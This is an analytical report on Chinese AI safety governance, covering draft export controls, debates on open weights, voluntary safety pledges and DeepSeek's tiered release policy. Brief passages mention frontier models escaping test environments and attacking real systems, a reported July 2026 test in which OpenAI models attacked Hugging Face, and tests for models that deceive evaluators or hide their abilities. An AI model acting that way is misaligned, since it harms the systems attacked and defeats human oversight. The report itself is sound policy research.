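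Chinese officials are plainly aware of the danger of losing control of AI, despite the gaps in the rules. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. But the regulator's concern matters little for judging developers until it becomes a requirement.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

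On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. This was the first Chinese proposal to attach legal consequences to the raw capability of AI models.

Two of the entries concern cyberattacks. As the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, adapting it to evade defences and varying it to avoid detection. The ban would apply to technology that meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it meets specified benchmarks. This lighter restriction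 makes sense because defenders also look for vulnerabilities to repair them.

Another entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training | None. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold |
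| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking organisation |

The third condition could bring a model under export control because it scores well on safety. That would be strange for a rule meant only to improve safety, but it makes more sense if the rule is also meant to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk interprets the model entries as mainly protecting intellectual property and the cyber entries as mainly protecting state security. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave a safety reason for the AI controls as a whole, saying they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

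The draft places few limits on the main route by which Chinese models reach foreign users. Technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the controls. For new open-source releases of restricted technology, the ministries propose automatic licences. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company declares them. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an API or an app. Installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

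It is less clear how the draft would treat a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, advises companies to consider a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended use as well as its product name. On that reading, a tool built for attacks would be easier to classify than a chatbot that can carry them out among many other things. The cyber thresholds could give companies a reason to measure such abilities, since they can't tell whether a technology meets a benchmark without some kind of test. But the draft doesn't require them to publish the results or add safeguards.

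As far as the public record shows, the export bans and licence requirements had not taken effect by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still called them a proposal, although the law firm may have written it some weeks earlier.

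One part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), the duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The main details a company must supply are the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. They don't include safety test results. The announcement doesn't mention publishing weights as a separate case, but ChinaTalk notes that the form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. If so, the government would at least learn of such a release in advance.

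The proposal would exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the final list appears. Companies that rush to publish their weights would have less time to test them.

### The debate on tiered control of open weights

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would reach open weights more directly. Their general idea is tiered governance, in which the state treats models differently according to how dangerous they are. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe them as follows:

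| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Companies file it with the regulator and can open it |
| Strategic and frontier | Companies need a security assessment, and export controls apply |
| Core technology that affects national security | Companies generally may not open it, or may do so only within strict limits |

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Of these proposals, Huang's would come closest to requiring dangerous-capability evaluations, because a developer would have to find out whether its model belonged on the list before publishing the weights.

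The argument for controlling the release of model weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published or see where they go. Some of the arguments against control also concern security. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces that have a model's weights can run it offline on confidential data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for and help China spread its technical standards abroad.

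A senior engineer at Z.ai also told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models on a scale that would threaten the country's security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but less convincing for criminals or terrorists, who can rent the hardware and may need only a few successful runs. The engineer was also speaking about threats to China, and a model that poses little danger to the Chinese state could still do serious harm elsewhere.

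There is little evidence for Cheung and Wang's view that Beijing is converging on the tiered approach. By their own account, legal scholars and party media were discussing it, but it had not reached legislation by August 2026. The October export draft moved only partly in that direction. It grades technologies, as Chen suggested, but offers automatic licences for open-source releases at the level where Chen wanted a security assessment. Concordia AI summed up the draft in late October as "not the end of open weight".

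Reuters reported in early July 2026 that, in MOFCOM's private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. On 27 July, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, one of the four Chinese models above the two-trillion-parameter threshold that the ministries would propose in October.

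## Voluntary safety pledges and whether they were kept

Chinese law does not require developers to test for frontier risk, but some companies have voluntarily promised to manage it. Z.ai and two other Chinese companies signed an international pledge introduced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A larger group, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese pledge in December 2024. The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required each company to publish a specific document by a deadline.

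### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Z.ai was the only Chinese signatory. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

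Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, begins with four duties:

1. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
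3. Explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, if nothing can bring the risk back down, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Four other clauses cover investment in safety, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The pledge leaves companies a lot of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, and they can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They can also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

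Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. MiniMax and 01.AI could hardly have written a framework before the summit, so it is fairer to judge them on what they published later.

### The Chinese commitments

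China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides, published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The ministry's research institute, CAICT, led the work. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Z.ai, MiniMax, Huawei, SenseTime, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

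Moonshot and StepFun are not among the 22 companies that signed the Chinese pledge. Five of the 22 joined later, by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot did not sign the Seoul pledge either.

The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but Singer argues that the ministry's support gives them particular weight. He also points out that the alliance's earlier recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happens again, the gaps in the 2024 text could also affect future law.

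### How the two pledges compare

Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents, and concluded that the Chinese one was probably modelled on the Seoul one. They are most alike on testing and internal organisation.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments of 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | Internal and external teams look for severe and novel threats | Expert teams test each model before release or update, with priority to general abilities and uses such as medicine, finance and law | Partial |
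| Risk thresholds | Levels at which severe risk is intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines | Weak |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risk below the threshold | No such promise | None |
| Transparency | A published safety framework by February 2025, then public reporting on how the company applies it | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and potential risks, with no deadline | Partial |
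| Security of weights | Strong protection for unreleased weights, including against insiders | Access controls for business data and regular penetration tests of infrastructure, but no mention of weights | Partial |
| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team | Close |
| Training data | No specific duty | Detection and removal of poisoned data | Chinese only |
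| Open-source releases | No specific duty | "Appropriate" safety measures | Chinese only |

Only one Seoul commitment, the promise not to proceed when a risk can't be kept below an intolerable level, has no equivalent in the Chinese commitments. Suppose a company's tests find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that no safeguard reliably prevents it. A Seoul signatory that has classed this risk as intolerable must not release the model. A company bound only by the Chinese commitments could release it, as long as it had followed its own risk procedures and told the public about the danger.

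A risk baseline could in principle work like a threshold, but the Chinese text attaches no consequence to crossing one and doesn't say that it should concern severe harm. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), a report on industry practice, gives some idea of how companies apply the concept. It uses Alibaba as its example of a company with red lines, citing the compliance points Alibaba has defined for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It uses OpenAI as its example for frontier risk criteria.

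Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing promise. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, the government may have wanted to avoid anything that looked like overregulation. Neither CAICT nor the alliance has confirmed his interpretation.

The Chinese commitments address open-source releases, which the Seoul text leaves out even though they are the main business of several Chinese developers. But the clause lets each company decide which measures are "appropriate", so outsiders have little to check.

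### The second round

CAICT presented a revised version, called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It worked with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The document is a shared list of promises, unlike the safety frameworks that each company writes for its own models under the Seoul commitments.

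The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The text that Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reprinted from CAICT has two main changes:

- The sixth commitment now asks companies to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations.
- A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in identifying and reducing risks.

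The sixth commitment now refers to frontier risks, though Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that it doesn't define them. The 2024 version had asked companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which comes close to loss of control. The 2025 version dropped that wording and mentions only abuse by people. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the drafters were probably aware of these dangers. The commitments still don't include a promise to stop.

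Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, saying that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

CAICT's documents partly support the objection. Its announcement includes the new text but no list of signatories. Its January 2026 report gives a total of 22 signatories for the 2024 commitments but no separate number for the 2025 version. Unless another list exists, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company had abandoned the pledge.

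### What the Chinese alliance disclosed

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting information about how companies were carrying out the commitments. By July, 18 companies had described their measures, and the alliance's website presented 43 practices. These practices cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. This follow-up came within eight months of the commitments and is more than many voluntary pledges receive.

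But the disclosures don't show whether any particular company kept its promises. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail on individual companies' practices. The 18 companies were also reporting on their own work. In July 2025, CAICT said it would promote the new version through disclosure and testing. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still described such tests as future work and said they could ensure that companies' disclosures are true. As of that report, then, CAICT had announced no systematic check of the companies' claims.

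The same report is surprisingly frank about problems in areas that the commitments cover:

- **Safety teams.** In large companies, AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which has difficulty coordinating the technical, research and legal departments.
- **Testing.** For sensitive uses such as finance and medicine, which the second commitment singles out, specialised tests are limited and companies' ability to test their own models varies.
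- **Sharing information.** Companies have no common platform for exchanging data on vulnerabilities and incidents, so most cannot learn from one another's problems.

These observations cover the industry in general, so they don't prove that any one signatory broke its commitments. They do suggest that many companies still had basic work to do a year after the alliance published the commitments. The report's examples of company practice mostly concern conventional security. Tencent has a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure, and the speech-technology company iFlytek audits its code. The report cites Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research for tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators or hides its abilities.

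### Who delivered on the Seoul promise

Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, shortly after the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia followed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, gave the following picture in December 2025:

| Signatories | What they had published |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | A safety framework |
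| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung | A safety framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute | No safety framework |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai | No safety framework |

Twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China had kept their pledges, but none of the three from China had. Elmgren and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the Chinese companies in October. The sample is very small, and France's Mistral, which signed at the same time as Z.ai, had not kept its pledge either.

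Z.ai's record is the only one in dispute. In a November 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that Z.ai had published a framework and was still implementing it. METR's index listed no such document a month later. In its July 2026 report, with evidence up to 3 June, the institute also found that Z.ai had no published framework. The earlier entry may have come from Z.ai's answers to a survey, since the institute used survey answers for some other companies on the sheet. The later finding is more reliable because it agrees with METR's.

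The Chinese signatories' record had apparently not improved by mid-2026. METR still counted twelve policies in June, none of them Chinese. These checks can't rule out that Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI published a policy afterwards. DeepSeek later published a risk policy, but it doesn't count towards the Seoul commitments because the company never signed them. The policy is more relevant to the Chinese commitments, under which DeepSeek had promised to disclose its safety measures.

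### How well the Western signatories kept their word

Publishing a framework was only part of the Seoul promise, and many Western companies did poorly on the rest. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one part.

The published frameworks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would reach only 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. It also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them.

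xAI is a good example of a company that delivered the document without delivering all of its required contents. The Future of Life Institute found that no procedure connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment. The fourth Seoul clause requires exactly such a procedure.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause pledges, some of which now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, but its promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

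The Western record is therefore a weak standard for judging Chinese companies, but Western companies are easier to hold to account. Outsiders noticed that Anthropic had loosened its promise because they could compare the old policy with the new one, whereas they could not tell if Z.ai loosened any internal policy it may have.

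## Companies' written risk policies

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published what appears to be the first safety framework from a Chinese frontier developer. The 12-page summary, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要* ("Summary of DeepSeek's AI systemic risk management policy"), is in the transparency centre of the company's website. It covers the severe risks DeepSeek tests for, the conditions for releasing a model and who approves a release. DeepSeek had previously made public little more than its signature on the Chinese commitments of 2024 and general statements that it tested its models.

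### The four risks and the two release channels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company worries about the first two because AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks, for example by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception.

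None of the four risks is a category of political content, so the policy goes well beyond the tests a chatbot must pass before its launch in China. It more closely resembles the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which lists the same four risks and adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy also uses the EU's term "systemic risk". Under the Code, developers should publish a summary of their framework where this helps to reduce risk. DeepSeek probably based its policy on the Code. It may have had a legal reason, since the EU's rules apply to powerful models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based, but press reports on the policy don't mention one.

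For each risk, DeepSeek asks three questions in order, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available in this release channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

The second question separates models that can deceive people from those that also tend to. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but much less useful for assessing misuse of open weights, because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

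The answer to the third question depends on how people access the model, so DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its hosted service, which includes its website and API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that approval for the hosted service does not automatically allow the company to publish the weights. DeepSeek could keep a model on its own servers indefinitely if it judged the weights too dangerous to publish.

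That would be a big change for a company known for giving its models away, but DeepSeek has not yet named any model that it will withhold under the policy. It reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let users keep their data on their own machines and make society less dependent on any single provider.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with two sets of models that other developers have already released. One set is open-weight models, and the other is frontier models, which developers offer through controlled channels such as an API.

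| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented margin of safety, and approval by the ethics committee |

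A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The red-line analysis estimates how close a model comes to that level after safeguards.

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be L1 for biology and L2 for cyberattacks. Separate tiers are sensible because a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, which an average score would hide.

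For example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the best hosted model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 65. The new model is L2 because its score falls between the other two, so DeepSeek can't publish its weights without a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's unchanged model falls to L1 because it is now weaker than the best open-weight model.

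### The case for relative tiers and the case against

The main argument for relative tiers is that a release should be judged only by the danger it adds. Once criminals can download a model that scores 70, one that scores 65 gives them little they didn't already have. If DeepSeek held back the weaker model, honest users would lose a useful model and criminals would use the rival's. Relative tiers are also practical. Nobody knows exactly what score on a hacking test corresponds to a serious threat to a power grid, but a company can find out fairly easily whether its model beats another on the same test.

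The main argument against them is that each release can loosen the standard for the next. The example continues below with another invented number, a red-line score of 75, above which DeepSeek would consider the weights too dangerous to publish.

| Event | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes a model | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 |
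| A rival publishes stronger weights | 70 | 80 | 65 | L1 |
| DeepSeek finishes a better model | 70 | 80 | 78 | L2 |
| Another rival publishes stronger weights | 79 | 80 | 78 | L1 |

In the third row, the red-line analysis should stop the release, because 78 is above the red line. In the fourth row, the same model is L1, the only tier that doesn't call for a red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could publish weights that it had considered too dangerous shortly before. A more general rule might still prevent this, since 程 reports that DeepSeek will not release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. But it is unclear how strict the ordinary L1 assessment is, or whether DeepSeek would judge the model's danger by itself or only relative to what the rival had already released.

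The bar rises when DeepSeek publishes an L2 or L3 model, or when a competitor publishes a stronger one, whether or not that competitor has safety rules. DeepSeek's L1 releases can't raise it because they are by definition weaker than a model that is already available. DeepSeek's main competitors in open weights are other Chinese companies, and none of them is known to have a published safety framework. By releasing a stronger model, even the least careful of them could therefore determine how much scrutiny DeepSeek's next model receives.

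The argument about added danger is also weaker at the boundary between L2 and L3, which depends on hosted models. If the best hosted model's score rises from 80 to 90, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2, even though nobody can download anything nearly as strong. This drop is less serious than the one to L1 because L2 still requires a red-line analysis, but DeepSeek would no longer have to document a margin of safety.

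A score also leaves out some of what makes a model useful to an attacker, such as how little it costs to run. DeepSeek is known for its low prices, and if its 65-point model cost a tenth as much to run as the rival's 70-point model, it could give many more people access to a dangerous ability.

DeepSeek seems to have anticipated part of the problem. When it estimates a risk, it records the severity and likelihood of the harm, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. The marginal contribution is the danger that one release adds, while the cumulative contribution should show whether a series of small additions has become a large one. However, 程 describes the cumulative contribution only as something DeepSeek records, and doesn't mention any level at which it would block a release or change a model's tier.

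L2 is likely to matter most. DeepSeek V4-Pro was among the strongest open-weight models in 2026, so a better successor would probably start in L2. L3 will rarely apply while Chinese models remain about half a year behind the American frontier, although a model could reach L3 in a single risk area.

### Red lines and the margin of safety

At L2 and L3, the policy's value depends on where DeepSeek draws its red lines. The company says it bases them mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). That is a frank and fair description of the state of the field. But press accounts give no specific red line for any of the four risks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, by comparison, at least describes who would get help, with what, and compared with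 which tools.

At L3, the remaining risk must be below the red line by a margin of safety that DeepSeek has documented internally. The margin allows for errors in the risk estimate. Suppose DeepSeek puts a model's risk at 70 on a scale where the red line is 90. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 points, the true risk is at most 80, which leaves a margin of 10, but if it could be wrong by 25, the true risk might be 95, which is above the red line. The margin is therefore reliable only if DeepSeek is honest about the uncertainty in its estimate, which is one of the five things it records. It is unclear how large the margin must be, and 程 lists measuring it among the hardest tests the policy will face in practice.

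DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is the most interesting option for a company that wants to keep publishing weights, because users who download the model can't simply switch off the protection. They might still be able to train the ability back in, so DeepSeek would need to check how much effort that takes.

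### Testing without service-layer safeguards

If DeepSeek might publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. For the same reason, at L2 its policy prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release.

DeepSeek's policy relies mainly on training to prevent the harms it covers. The company checks where its training data comes from, cleans and filters the data, and later trains the model on high-quality annotated examples. The policy also relies on licence terms that prohibit those harms, but these terms will not stop a criminal.

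Testing the model with the filters off shows how it behaves when someone first downloads it, but not what it can do once an attacker has trained away its refusals. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then tested that version. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe no such test. Without one, it would be hard to properly answer the policy's first question, about what the model can do.

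### The ethics committee

An AI technology ethics committee oversees and implements DeepSeek's AI risk management policy. Its seven or more members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and include a chair and two vice-chairs. The committee can also invite outside experts. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek needs the committee's approval before it publishes the weights of any L2 or L3 model.

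The committee's existence proves little by itself, because China's trial rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, already require companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to have a committee of at least seven members. DeepSeek has also given its committee a specific power over open-weight releases. A company could comply with the rules by having its committee review research proposals, without giving it a say in what the company publishes.

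It is hard to predict whether the committee would use this power against the company's interests. Its members work for DeepSeek, and some come from the teams that build and sell the models. They know the technology well but have reasons to want a launch to go ahead. It is unclear how the committee votes, whether a majority is enough and whether DeepSeek's chief executive can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the same kind of uncertainty. 刘 also doubts that companies will enforce their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

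### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek has published only a summary of its policy and keeps the most important records, including the margin of safety, internal. If it publishes an L3 model, outsiders will have to trust that the margin exists. They could check the tier more easily, by downloading the model and comparing its results with those of other open-weight models on the same tests. This check would be only approximate unless DeepSeek names its tests and reference models.

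The policy's most useful promise for outsiders concerns the model card, a document that describes a model and accompanies its release. DeepSeek says it will publish one with every general-purpose model, and a longer technical report where appropriate. According to 程, these documents will contain:

- basic facts such as the version, number of parameters, licence and intended uses
- a description of the training data and of how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
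- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risks it covered
- a summary of the test results, including any from outside testers
- the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision

The last three items would be model-specific evidence of safety practice, and the promise will be easy to check when DeepSeek releases its first general-purpose model after 3 December. The policy asks only for a summary of the results, so a card could technically meet the promise with a few vague sentences.

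Press accounts mention no requirement for an outside audit, either of individual release decisions or of whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The company has commissioned at least one outside test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared about a week before the policy. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a paid evaluation, but Concordia AI tested one model. An audit of the policy would have to examine other evidence, such as the committee's minutes and the reasons for its decisions.

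### The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Chinese developers already had a detailed template for such a policy. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Any developer of general-purpose models can use it, and it covers the whole process of identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility.

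The framework analyses each risk in three parts:

- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, what tools and permissions it has, and who supervises it.
- **Threat source:** where the danger comes from, for example a criminal, a careless user or the model's own behaviour.
- **Enabling capability:** the ability that makes the harm possible.

A bank's security staff might use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair the bank's own systems on an isolated network. The capability is present, but the environment is controlled and no obvious attacker has access. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the capability is the same, but anyone can be the threat source and nobody supervises the environment. The method, like DeepSeek's separate channels, leads to the conclusion that a company can't judge a model's risk without knowing how people will get access to it.

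The framework then sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level. A red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones.

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the yellow line and the red line | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
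| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

A model's zone depends on the harm it could do, so unlike a tier in DeepSeek's system, it doesn't change because a competitor has released something stronger. In the example with invented scores, the model with 78 points would stay beyond the red line at 75 after the rival's release. But the framework's users have to decide in advance how much danger is too much, a decision that relative tiers make easier to postpone.

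No company is known to have adopted the framework as its own policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it to test a range of models, but this doesn't bind the models' developers. DeepSeek may have come closest. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026) reports that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the framework when it wrote its policy. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is weak evidence. The claim is plausible, though, because both the policy and the framework use red lines and consider a model's environment as well as its abilities. Even if the claim is true, the framework was only one influence on the policy, and DeepSeek chose a different system of tiers.

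### How the two documents compare with Western policies

The table compares the two Chinese documents on the nine elements that METR found in Western safety policies. DeepSeek's policy covers the company's own conduct, whereas the Shanghai framework is advice to others, so a strong entry in the last column doesn't mean that any developer has promised to follow that practice.

| Element | DeepSeek's policy, as reported | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework |
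|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Partial: tiers relative to other models, and red lines without published details | Yes: yellow and red lines |
| Model weight security | Yes: protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes: training, service filters, licence terms and model cards | Yes, with stronger measures in the yellow zone |
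| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes: no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes: the red zone |
| Conditions for halting development | None reported | Yes: the red zone |
| Full capability elicitation | Partial: tests without service filters | Partial: the analysis considers who might misuse the model and in what setting |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Partial: before each release, with no reported schedule for repeating tests | Yes: throughout the model's life |
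| Accountability | Partial: an internal committee, with outside experts if needed | Yes: internal governance and outside oversight |
| Updating | Partial: DeepSeek calls the policy adaptable, with no reported schedule for revising it | Yes: regular revision |

As written, DeepSeek's policy is comparable to the weaker half of Western policies. It covers most of the elements to some degree. Its clearest gap is that it has no condition for halting development, but four of the twelve policies METR examined also lacked one.

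A model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. DeepSeek's policy, as reported, includes security measures that should make an unreleased model harder for outsiders to steal. But its tiers apply to a "candidate release", and the steps after an unacceptable result concern whether and in what form to release the model. A developer worried about losing control of a model would also want a rule for when to stop training it or using it internally.

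DeepSeek's policy is stronger than many Western ones on open weights. Most Western frameworks come from companies that mainly sell hosted services, so they can rely on filters and account bans. DeepSeek assumes that these protections will disappear, and it treats releasing weights as a separate decision with its own tests. It has also promised to report with every release how the model fared under its policy, though it has yet to show that it will do so. Meta never published such an assessment for its most advanced open models.

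### What the other companies have in writing

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are not known to have published a comparable policy. METR's June 2026 count included no Chinese company, and the press reports on DeepSeek's policy in December mention no earlier policy from a Chinese company.

Some of these companies have other documents about responsible AI. Tencent introduced principles in 2018 under which AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Alibaba has its compliance red lines, and it set up a technology ethics committee in 2022. Documents like these can guide a company's work, but they don't identify a dangerous level of biological or cyber ability or commit the company to act when a model reaches it. Terms of use and model licences are even further from a safety framework, because they set rules for users and don't restrict what the developer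 releases.

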